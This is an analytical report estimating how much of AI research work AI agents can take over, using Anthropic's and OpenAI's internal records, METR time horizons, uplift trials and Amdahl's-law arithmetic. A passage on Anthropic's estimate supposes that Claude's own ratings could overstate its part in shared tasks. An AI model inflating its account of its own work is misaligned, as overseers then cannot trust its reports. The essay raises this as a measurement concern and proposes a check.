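Anthropic's main figure covers all of its AI R&D work, so it is closer to the share this report is meant to estimate. The company estimates that Claude led 26% of this work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to The Rundown AI, Claude "led" a task if it completed most of it from a broad prompt under human supervision. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found out why a data pipeline had broken, repaired and tested it, and asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

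The estimate weights tasks by human working time, so a ten-hour task counts ten times as much as a one-hour task. The 26% includes all the hours in tasks that Claude led, even if Claude did only part of the work. If "most" means more than half, Claude did between 13% and 26% of all the hours through these tasks. It may also have done an unknown part of the other 74% by helping with tasks it didn't lead.

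The share of tasks Claude led can also rise much faster than the share of work it did, because a task counts only once Claude's part passes a threshold. Suppose Claude did 45% of every task in February and 55% in August. The share it led would go from 0% to 100%, although it had taken over only another tenth of the work. Anthropic's tasks surely vary more than that, so the effect would be smaller, but the rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't mean Claude was doing 26 times as much work.

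The estimate also relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, and a similar bias could lead Claude to overstate its part in a shared task. If the bias stayed the same from February to August, it would distort the estimate's level more than its trend. Anthropic could check for this bias by asking engineers to rate a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

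Anthropic's 26% estimate is compatible with OpenAI's 46% rate because it also includes work that people kept for themselves, while OpenAI's rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. If a company's agents finished 46% of delegated work, and its researchers delegated half of their work, agents would finish 23% of the total.

### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) used the companies' records to challenge forecasts that extend METR's chart. The 80% horizons predicted from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one he found inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one he found inside Google.

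The predicted horizons are not METR measurements. Naam starts from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks, and converts it into an estimated METR horizon. For the 33 and the 41, he matches the estimate to the models each company used. In a separate comparison, he takes the strongest models available on September 1, which gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times Google's, so his internal horizons are

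26.7 hours / 133 ≈ 12 minutes for OpenAI

26.7 hours / 177 ≈ 9 minutes for Google

Google's data come from the Gemini 4 Argon model card, which describes the model and its tests. The table shows the horizons predicted from each of Naam's ratios, assuming he uses the same 12 and 9 minutes throughout.

| Compared with the internal horizons | Ratio for OpenAI | Ratio for Google | Predicted 80% horizon |
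|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark estimate for matching models | 33 | 41 | 6 to 7 hours |
| Benchmark estimate for the strongest models | 133 | 177 | 26.7 hours |
| Original AI 2027 scenario | 111 | 114 | 17 to 22 hours |

The ratios for matching models are the fairest. The ratios above 100 in the second row are about four times as large, mainly because they compare the best model anywhere with work that researchers did using other models. A predicted horizon of 6 to 7 hours is also believable, since it is close to what METR's curve gives for a 40-hour agent when β is 0.8.

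OpenAI's two October success rates also roughly support the 12-minute figure, since the curve through them has an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. But this is far below the two-hour lower edge of the data, so small errors in the rates change it a lot. If the rate for tasks of four to eight hours had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes, and at 37% it would be under 10 minutes. The 50% horizon would stay between 2.1 and 2.3 hours in all three cases. OpenAI also has data on tasks of other lengths, and success rates for tasks under an hour would make the 80% horizon much more certain.

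The gap is smaller at 50% success, where a work-week horizon of 40 hours is about 18 times the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's records. At 80% success, the ratio between the same two curves is about 26. The curve from OpenAI's records is flatter, so tasks have to be much shorter for agents to gain the same amount of reliability.

Impossible requests could produce such a flat curve, and Naam lists them among the objections to his argument. A researcher may ask for an analysis of data that don't exist, or for a speed-up that the hardware can't deliver. If 15% of requests are impossible, agents must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Excluding the impossible requests would raise the 80% horizon from about 16 minutes to about 34 minutes. METR, by contrast, repairs or removes the broken tasks it finds.

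The two meanings of an 80% horizon could matter even more. OpenAI's rates average over the easy and hard tasks in a band, so they describe a randomly chosen task. Moss thinks METR's published 80% horizons may be for a task of average difficulty, which would make them about ten times longer than horizons for a randomly chosen task. If the conversion from ECI preserves this difference, most of the factor of 33 comes from comparing two different quantities. The gap at 50% wouldn't change.

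Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. The two-band curves also show slow growth in the 80% horizon, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. But the 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours over the same period, a doubling time of about five months. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months on METR's new suite, with an interval that reaches 4.9. The internal records are therefore much clearer evidence of slow progress in reliability than of slow progress in the length of task that agents finish half the time.

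In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google sees no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D and finds that some components are being automated while people remain involved. An internal 80% horizon of about 9 minutes would fit both findings, although an agent can speed up a component even if it needs human help.

### Why the internal horizons are so much shorter

A gap of about 18-fold at 50% success still needs explaining. That figure uses a benchmark horizon of 40 hours, which is uncertain. The gap would be about 9-fold if the horizon were 20 hours and about 36-fold if it were 80.

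Errors in the human times could explain part of the gap. OpenAI may be estimating how long its own researchers would take, whereas METR uses people who are new to the task. In the duplicate-document example, the newcomer took three times as long as the researcher who had written the pipeline. If that ratio were typical, 2.2 hours inside OpenAI would be 6.6 hours on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 18 to a factor of 6. If METR's estimates for its longest tasks were also twice too long, the gap would shrink to a factor of 3. Both errors are hypothetical, but they could also go the other way, and the true gap is wider if OpenAI's estimates are too long.

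Naam puts most weight on messiness, arguing that automatic scoring favors well-defined tasks over the messy ones in real work. METR's code studies support him, since reviewers rejected much of the code that had passed its tests. METR has replied that agents' results on its more expensive tasks are closer to OpenAI's figures. We should expect this if messiness explains much of the gap, because open-ended tasks that experts must grade cost more to run. The reply also means that METR and Naam disagree less about agents' present abilities than his title suggests.

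Missing context is harder to separate from messiness. METR's instructions are meant to contain everything a newcomer needs, whereas a researcher may type two sentences and assume the agent knows which dataset the team stopped using last month. A frequent lack of such facts could explain why researchers often intervened in OpenAI's successful longer tasks. But researchers can also intervene to correct an agent's bad decision, which would point to weak judgment. OpenAI could distinguish these causes by classifying what the researchers wrote when they intervened.

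OpenAI's rule against interventions isn't stricter in itself than METR's standard, since agents on METR's tasks get no help either. It becomes stricter in practice because researchers also interrupt for reasons unrelated to failure. For example, they may change their minds after seeing an early result or add a request halfway through. If OpenAI counts these as interventions, its unaided success rate leaves out some good work.

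The success rate depends partly on which tasks researchers delegate. It rises if they give agents only tasks the agents are likely to finish. But a failed attempt may take a researcher only the few minutes needed to write the request, so it can also be worth trying agents on tasks they will probably fail, which lowers the rate. A researcher might also give the same problem to four agents and keep the best answer. If each session counts separately and only one agent succeeds, the success rate is 25%, although the researcher got what she wanted.

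Messiness and missing context seem the most likely main causes, because agents show the same weaknesses on tests where nobody chooses what to delegate. Epoch AI's models, for example, came closer to a contractor's standard than to an employee's. Errors in human times could plausibly add a factor of two or three. OpenAI could measure these effects directly by paying outside engineers to attempt a sample of its delegated tasks, using the same instructions the agents received. If the engineers also finished only half of the two-hour tasks, the instructions would be the problem.

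### Delegated tasks and all research labor

Even if agents completed every task delegated to them, their success rate would not show what share of research they can do. Suppose a team has 100 hours of work. If it gives agents 40 hours of tasks and they finish half, their success rate is 50% and they have done 20% of the work. A more cautious team might delegate only its easiest 10 hours. Its agents could have a 90% success rate but do only 9% of the work.

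Much of what researchers do isn't recorded in a coding agent's logs. OpenAI says that people still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. Some of this work happens in conversation or while a researcher reads a result and thinks about it. The logs can't show whether agents would fail at this work or whether researchers don't ask them to do it.

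The logs also contain work that nobody would have done by hand. A researcher who can start ten experiments in a few minutes may test ideas that weren't worth six hours each of her own time. The experiments count as sixty hours of human work in OpenAI's time bands, but without agents she would probably have run only one or two. Adding up the estimated human time of successful sessions would therefore overstate how much of researchers' previous workload agents had taken over.

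In October, the researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 of agent time a day, nearly ten times the median. If heavy users also start many more sessions, the success rates mostly reflect how well agents work for them. These users may write better instructions or have jobs that suit agents unusually well.

A company could avoid much of this selection by giving agents a random sample of its researchers' upcoming tasks, including those the researchers meant to do themselves. The researchers would have to spend time writing instructions even for tasks they expected the agent to fail. They would also have to describe in advance what the finished work should look like, and the company should also report the tasks for which they couldn't do this.

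## What measured speed-ups imply about the share

Without such a random sample, we can still estimate a minimum for the share from how much faster researchers work with AI. If AI doubles what a researcher gets done per hour, it must have saved time on a large part of her work. Arithmetic gives the smallest part that could account for the gain.

### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made this argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. Extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can be divided among them, so the other parts soon take up most of the running time. The same arithmetic applies to research with AI if the researcher keeps doing the same mix of work.

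Suppose a body of work takes T hours without AI. AI makes a share s of those hours a times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. The unaffected work still takes (1 − s)T hours, and the other work now takes sT/a. Labor uplift U is the old total divided by the new one:

U = T / ((1 − s)T + sT/a) = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

The new total has to include the time people spend instructing agents and checking their work. In the duplicate-document experiment, AI reduced six hours of work to one, so a was 6. If half of a researcher's hours went to experiments like that, her uplift would be 1/(0.5 + 0.5/6), or about 1.7.

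However large a becomes, U can't exceed 1/(1 − s). Therefore

s ≥ 1 − 1/U

An uplift of 2 requires at least 50% of the hours to be compressible, meaning that AI speeds them up. An uplift of 10 requires at least 90%. The true share must be higher, because these minimums would be enough only if the compressible work took no time with AI.

| Labor uplift | Minimum compressible share | Share if AI makes that work 20 times as fast | Share if 5 times as fast |
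|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| 2 | 50% | 53% | 63% |
| 4 | 75% | 79% | 94% |
| 10 | 90% | 95% | Impossible |

The minimum share of compressible hours equals the fraction of time saved. If AI cuts ten hours of work to eight, it has saved 20% of the time, so at least 20% of the hours must have been compressible.

### Trials with software developers

METR (2025) ran a controlled trial of AI's effect on developers' speed between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or barred AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The AI tools they used are long out of date, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The developers' own impressions are still relevant, though, because they believed AI had made them about 20% faster, an error of about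 40 percentage points.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on over 800 tasks (METR, 2026). AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). By Amdahl's law, only 18% and 4% of the hours need to be compressible to produce these central estimates, and both intervals include zero savings.

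METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

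A trial can miss a large gain if developers leave a few tasks out of it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Developers who run several agents at once, or work on something else while an agent runs, also can't easily say how long each task took. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it considers its data only very weak evidence of how much more.

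### One research task for everyone

METR's newest design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants all tried to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and each had eight hours of active human time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8.

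Nobody could pick easier work or hold back a task, so the selection problems of the earlier trial mostly disappear. But the 1.8 compares work done with two different AI models, so it doesn't measure how much either one helps over working by hand. It implies that at least 45% of the hours people spent on this task with Opus 4.6 were still compressible. If Opus 4.6 had already made people 1.5 times as fast as they were without AI, the total uplift would be about 2.7, and at least 63% of the hours the task takes without AI would be compressible.

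The task should also suit agents well, since it is bounded and a program can measure the result. It closely resembles one of the seven RE-Bench problems. A large speed-up on it is good evidence about that kind of engineering, but the pilot doesn't measure how many of a researcher's hours go to similar work.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

A company's rate of progress depends on all of its research work, including choosing what to work on. METR staff were at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out whether AI was speeding up that progress. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it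 had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR says this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

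Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could suggest a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. The result surprised many people who follow the subject closely. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

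Anthropic's private estimates were close to METR's. In August the company said in a public document that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the document's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

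Factors other than AI may also have contributed to the faster progress. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the increase over the old pace, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 1.9. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

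Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

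### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

AI progress depends on computing power as well as labor, so a doubling of progress doesn't imply a labor uplift of 2. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the labor uplift behind the doubling may be about 10. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted report.

Cotra measures progress in effective compute, which is the computing power used to train a model times the "compute multipliers" that researchers discover. A compute multiplier is a better algorithm or model design that gets more out of the same machines. Because the two are multiplied, their growth rates add up. Suppose multipliers supplied a share m of the old rate of progress, and growth in training compute supplied the other 1 − m. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate while total progress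 doubles, the contribution of multipliers must rise from m to 1 + m. Researchers must therefore improve them

(1 + m) / m

times as fast. That is 3 times if m is one-half and 2.5 times if m is two-thirds. Cotra's own estimate is about 2.5 to 3, but she uses 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

This step assumes that equal gains on the benchmark index correspond to equal growth in effective compute, so Lewis's objection about equal units applies. If recent points on the index have been easier to gain than earlier ones, progress has less than doubled.

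The next step is from multipliers to labor. Researchers need computing power for experiments to test their ideas, and Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute are similarly important. She combines them in a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics that multiplies the inputs together:

rate of finding multipliers ∝ labor^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If AI affects only labor, and the exponent on labor is 0.5, doubling the rate takes 2² = 4 times as much labor and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times as much. With an exponent of 0.7, tripling the rate takes about 5 times as much labor, and with 0.3 it takes about 39 times as much.

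An uplift of 39 is hard to believe. If experiment compute is that much of a bottleneck, AI has probably helped in some way other than by speeding up labor. For example, agents might catch bugs before an expensive run, so researchers learn more from the same machines. Faster growth in experiment compute or headcount would also reduce the uplift needed. Cotra's calculation leaves out these possibilities, so her estimate is too high if they matter.

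Diminishing returns push the estimate up. Each new multiplier is harder to find than the last, and before AI helped much, growth in staff and machines made up for this. Suppose a year of progress at the old pace makes the next advance 40% harder, and growth in staff and machines used to raise research effort by 40% a year. If researchers find multipliers twice as fast, a year of progress makes the next advance 1.4² ≈ 2 times as hard, but growth in staff and machines still multiplies effort by only 1.4. AI has to supply another factor of 1.4, on top of the factor of 2 that doubled the pace. Labor uplift must therefore grow from 2² = 4 to (2 × 1.4)² ≈ 8 within the year.

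Cotra estimates that the uplift needed today is perhaps tenfold, and says that substantially more or less is plausible. By a tenfold uplift she means the equivalent of everyone at Anthropic having ten days for each day that passes outside, which is stronger than giving each researcher a team of ten.

The table repeats the calculation for other figures that METR mentions, using m = 1/2. These calculations assume that AI caused all of the acceleration and do not account for diminishing returns.

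| Overall progress | Finding multipliers | Labor uplift | Minimum compressible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times as fast | 2.6 | 61% |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 69% |
| 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 87% |
| 3 | 5 | 25 | 96% |

The uplift varies by a factor of ten between the top and bottom rows, but the minimum share varies much less. Even if progress were only 1.3 times as fast and AI had caused 80% of the increase, the minimum would be 54%. If Cotra's assumptions about labor and compute are roughly right, this is stronger evidence than the developer trials provide that AI speeds up a large part of research.

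Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing for himself, calculates that doubling the speed of R&D takes a much lower researcher uplift, about 3.5. He uses exponents that Greenblatt suggested, 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. An uplift of that size would require at least 72% of hours to be compressible, compared with 90% for an uplift of 10. Kwa's exponents are nearly the same as Cotra's. Most of the difference in uplift arises because Kwa applies the doubling directly to R&D, without adjusting for diminishing returns, whereas Cotra starts from a doubling of overall progress, part of which comes from training compute.

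### When cheap work changes the mix

Amdahl's law compares the time that the same work takes with and without AI, but in practice researchers do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. METR (2026) therefore separates three measures of uplift: how much faster people can do their old tasks, how much longer their new tasks would have taken without AI, and how much more value they produce. Under some simplifying assumptions, the uplift in value lies between the other two.

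In one of METR's examples, a software engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take 1 hour each, and half making code changes, which take 5 hours each. AI cuts a code change to 1 hour and doesn't help with documents. If the engineer still splits the day equally, output rises from 4 documents and 0.8 code changes to 4 of each. METR measures the value of this output as the square root of the product of the two counts.

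| Measure | Uplift | Minimum share from 1 − 1/U |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 1.67 | 40% |
| Value | 2.24 | 55% |
| New tasks | 3 | 67% |

Exactly half of the engineer's original hours were compressible. The uplift on old tasks gives a correct minimum for this share, but the other two uplifts give values above the true share, so they are not valid minimums.

Cotra's uplift of 10 comes from the rate at which Anthropic finds improvements, so it is closer to a measure of value. The 90% is therefore not a strict minimum for the share of the old mix of work that AI speeds up. If value followed a Cobb-Douglas function, as it does in METR's example, the uplift would be a^s rather than the result of Amdahl's formula, where s is the share of work that AI speeds up and a is how many times as fast that work becomes. Making half of the work 100 times as fast would then produce an uplift of 10, since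 100^0.5 = 10. With a fixed mix, speeding up half of the work could never produce an uplift above 2.

Research probably falls between these cases. Extra experiments can make up for some weakness in judgment, because a researcher who can't tell which of five ideas is best can test all five. But extra experiments don't help much if nobody has time to interpret the results.

Kwa found evidence that the mix of work at Anthropic has changed. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose coding used to take half of their time and AI speeds up only coding. If they needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double their code output, because the other work would fill the whole day. Under these assumptions, an eightfold increase is possible only if the proportions changed.

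With the Cobb-Douglas formula, the same increase gives an uplift of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. Kwa's estimate stayed close to 2.8 across a range of assumptions about how well code can replace other work, but it depends more on the value of the additional code. If AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, and speeds up routine code more than important code, the estimate falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. His central estimate is 2.5, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

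### What people report about themselves

Self-reports can greatly overstate uplift if people count work they would otherwise never have done. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such work "Cadillac tasks". One author began using Claude Code to build personal apps, each taking minutes instead of months. His productivity didn't rise nearly that much. He had hardly written any personal software before, which suggests that the apps weren't worth much to him.

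METR (2026) looked for this effect in a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. Under Amdahl's law, the speed figure would imply a minimum compressible share of 67%, and the value figures would imply a minimum of 29% to 50%.

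The value figures may also be too high. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10 or more. METR could look at public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the lowest gains of any group in the survey. They may have been more careful because they knew about the 2025 trial, or AI may help less with their work.

Cotra notes that her estimate fits informal reports from Anthropic staff, who put their uplift at about 12. These reports add little support, because the staff may be counting extra work at the time it would have taken by hand. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The calculation from measured progress is better evidence, despite its assumptions, because it doesn't depend on guesses about how long work would have taken.

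### Compressible hours and short tasks

Even a reliable figure for compressible hours would not measure the short-horizon share, because AI can speed up long tasks too. If AI makes every part of a 200-hour investigation twice as fast, all 200 hours are compressible, but none belong to short tasks under a 16-hour limit.

Conversely, a manager who spends the week judging short research proposals may have a short-horizon share of 100% but save almost no time with AI, because she has to read each one carefully herself.

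Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August. Handing over 26% of the hours completely, with no other change, would give an uplift of only 1.35. To reach 10 with the same mix of work, people would have to do the other 74% about 7.4 times as fast. Claude's share was rising quickly and may have been higher by October, but an uplift near 10 would probably still require AI to speed up much of the work that people led.

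To convert one share into the other, we need to know how much of the compressible work is in short tasks. Call that fraction p, and let q be the fraction of the remaining work that is in short tasks. Then

short-horizon share = s × p + (1 − s) × q

If s is 90%, q can change the short-horizon share by at most 10 percentage points, so the share depends mostly on p. With q at 50%, it is 32% if p is 30% and 86% if p is 90%. None of the trials, surveys or progress estimates measures p.

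## Estimating the short-horizon share

Nobody has published a breakdown of research hours by task length, so any estimate has to assume one. The invented breakdown used here puts 20% of hours in tasks of about half an hour, 25% in 2-hour tasks, 25% in 8-hour tasks, 20% in 40-hour tasks and 10% in 160-hour investigations. For a researcher who works 1,600 hours a year, that means 640 half-hour tasks, 200 two-hour tasks, 50 eight-hour tasks, 8 week-long tasks and one four-week investigation.

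Adding up the hours by task length gives the short-horizon share. Tasks of up to 4 hours account for 45% of the hours, and tasks of up to 16 hours account for 70%.

### Adding the success curve

To estimate how much of this work an agent could finish, we multiply the hours at each task length by the agent's chance of success on METR's logistic curve, with β = 0.8. The table does this for two 50% time horizons: 40 hours, the work week that recent agents reportedly reach on METR's longer tasks, and 3 hours, which is close to what OpenAI sees inside the company. An agent with a 3-hour horizon would succeed on about 51% of typical two-to-four-hour tasks and 37% of typical four-to-eight-hour tasks. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's rates in October were 46% and 35%.

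| Task length | Share of hours | Success, 40-hour horizon | Hours finished per 100 | Success, 3-hour horizon | Hours finished per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 hours | 20% | 97% | 19.4 | 81% | 16.1 |
| 2 hours | 25% | 92% | 22.9 | 58% | 14.5 |
| 8 hours | 25% | 78% | 19.6 | 31% | 7.8 |
| 40 hours | 20% | 50% | 10.0 | 11% | 2.2 |
| 160 hours | 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 4% | 0.4 |
| Total | 100% | | 74 | | 41 |

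The short-horizon share describes the work itself, so it would be 45% or 70% even if AI agents didn't exist. The two totals measure how much of that work a particular agent could do, and they rise whenever the agent improves. They are close to the shares and easy to confuse with them, but they count different hours. The 74-hour total includes 32 hours from tasks longer than 4 hours. The 41-hour total includes about 10 hours from such tasks and leaves out 14 hours of shorter work that the agent would fail.

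*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) gives the curve's shape some further support. It applied a method like Nguyen and Fithian's to METR's original tasks, and a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time accounted for 81% of the variation. However, the bottom two rows of the table extend the line beyond the length of those tasks.

A large error in the horizon produces a proportionally smaller error in the estimated share. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. The top of that range is nearly five times the bottom, but in this calculation the share rises only from 30% to 50% between them. Each doubling of the horizon adds about 9 percentage points.

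Longer horizons also stop helping much with short tasks fairly soon. In *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) contrast an engineer who checks an agent's code every few hours of work with one who wants the agent to finish the longest task it can. The first engineer's gains are limited because the agent's success rate within each interval can't exceed 100%. In the table, an agent with a 400-hour horizon would finish only 2 more hours of the short work than the 40-hour agent, but 16 more hours of the longer work. A laboratory that confined its agents to 4-hour tasks would therefore miss out on more completed work as agents improved.

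### Counting only reliable tasks

In the totals above, a 25% chance of finishing a 160-hour investigation counts as 40 hours of work done. That is correct on average, but it is hard to plan a project around. Suppose a team hands over only tasks the agent has at least an 80% chance of completing. The 40-hour agent's limit is then about 7 hours, so it gets the half-hour and two-hour tasks, which make up 45% of the hours. The 3-hour agent's limit is 32 minutes, so it gets only the half-hour tasks, which make up 20% of the hours.

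These figures can jump because the invented breakdown has only five task lengths. The agent with a 40-hour horizon misses the 80% standard on eight-hour tasks by less than two percentage points. With a 46-hour horizon it would pass, and the share of hours it could take on would rise from 45% to 70%. With a horizon of 2.2 hours, the figure calculated earlier from OpenAI's records, it could take on none of the work. A real team's task lengths would be spread more smoothly, so its figure would change gradually, but requiring 80% reliability would still rule out a large part of the work.

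### The cost of explaining and checking

So far the calculation treats every finished task as free. In practice somebody has to explain the task to the agent and check what comes back. Let P be the hours a person spends on instructions, V the hours spent on checking, and S the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours. If the person redoes the whole task after a failure, delegating it takes

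P + V + (1 − S) × t

hours of human time instead of t. Delegation saves time only if P + V is less than S × t. At an 11% chance of success, for example, instructions and checking cancel the gain once they take 11% as long as the task itself.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, shows how much time reviewing and redoing a model's work can take. Its tasks come from 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average. OpenAI's announcement described the models as roughly 100 times as fast as experts. The paper also estimates the speedup when an expert asks a model for the work, reviews it, perhaps tries again, and does the task personally if nothing is good enough. On that basis, an expert using GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 1.39 times as fast as one working without it.

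GPT-5 is an old model now, and a better model's work would need less redoing. But Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates that review time alone would cap the speed-up at 3.6 even if every answer were perfect, which implies nearly two hours of review for a seven-hour task. The cap rises only if people can review faster or skip some of the review. GDPval also leaves out most of the work of giving instructions, because its tasks come fully specified. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that in real work, figuring out what the task is often takes effort, and that models did worse with less context.

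The next table adds time for instructions and checking to the earlier calculation. Both figures are invented. Instructions take 15 minutes, and checking takes a fifth of the human completion time, which is somewhat less than GDPval's review time would suggest.

| Task length | Instructions and checking, as share of task time | Time saved, 40-hour horizon | Time saved, 3-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
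| 0.5 hours | 70% | 27% | 11% |
| 2 hours | 33% | 59% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 55% | 8% |
| 40 hours | 21% | 29% | −9% |
| 160 hours | 20% | 5% | −16% |

If the team delegates only where this saves time, the 40-hour agent saves 40% of all hours instead of 74%, and the 3-hour agent saves 11% instead of 41%. Most of the saving comes from tasks of two to eight hours. Agents succeed most often on half-hour tasks, but writing the instructions takes half as long as doing the task. If the 3-hour agent needed 19 minutes of instructions instead of 15, it would save no time on these tasks. Agents fail more often on longer tasks. Once tasks reach about 15 hours, the team would spend more time checking the 3-hour agent's work than the successful work would save. For the 40-hour agent, the limit is about 220 hours.

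These estimates are probably too high for long tasks, because a person can often see within minutes that an attempt has failed, and may be able to repair it or reuse part of it. But the calculation leaves out the help that OpenAI's researchers often gave along the way on longer tasks. Harder work may also take longer to check. Liao and colleagues found that, within the same kind of scientific task, scientists followed up on an AI's answer more often when the request needed more expertise.

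### How much checking is enough

People can always save time by checking less, and then somebody else pays for the errors. Lijo treats checking as a search for a hidden mistake. If the draft contains one, the chance of still not having found it falls exponentially as the search goes on. Let κ be the average time it takes to find a mistake that is there, q the chance that the draft contains one, R the time to repair it, and c the time it costs if nobody catches it. The checking time that minimizes total time is

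V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

Below the error rate q†, checking isn't worth it.

If a mistake in a two-hour analysis takes half an hour to find on average and an hour to repair, and a missed one leads a colleague to spend 40 hours pursuing a false finding, then q† is about 1.3%. If the agent is wrong half the time, the best checking time is 110 minutes, so the researcher might as well have done the analysis herself. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the best checking time is 41 minutes.

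In this model, a better agent makes the work faster but not more accurate, because a sensible researcher checks less as the agent makes fewer errors. The rate of missed mistakes therefore stays at 1.3% until the agent is good enough to leave unchecked. To be 95% confident that the agent has reached that point, with an error rate below 1.3%, the researcher would have to check about 230 analyses of the same kind and find no mistakes. The invented year contains only 200 two-hour tasks in total. Routine jobs such as monitoring training runs might come up that often, but a new research question never will.

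Agents can do some of the checking, though they can also be too trusting. In a small experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked short briefs that another AI had written from company filings. When the prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, and in none when the prompt gave the true rate. The experiment used one model and one kind of document, so the percentages won't apply to research. But a reviewer of research who underestimates the error rate will probably also check less and miss more errors, because they have less reason to look.

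It is hard to tell which tasks are worth delegating, even from a randomized trial. Lijo reanalyzed METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers and found that the share of tasks AI helped with could be anywhere from 3% to 82%. Each task was done only once, with or without AI, so the trial could measure the average effect but not the effect on any single task.

### Where one task ends and the next begins

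All of these figures depend on how the work was divided into tasks, which is the largest uncertainty in the estimate. METR requires that a task not split trivially into independent pieces, as a set of a thousand separate mathematics problems would.

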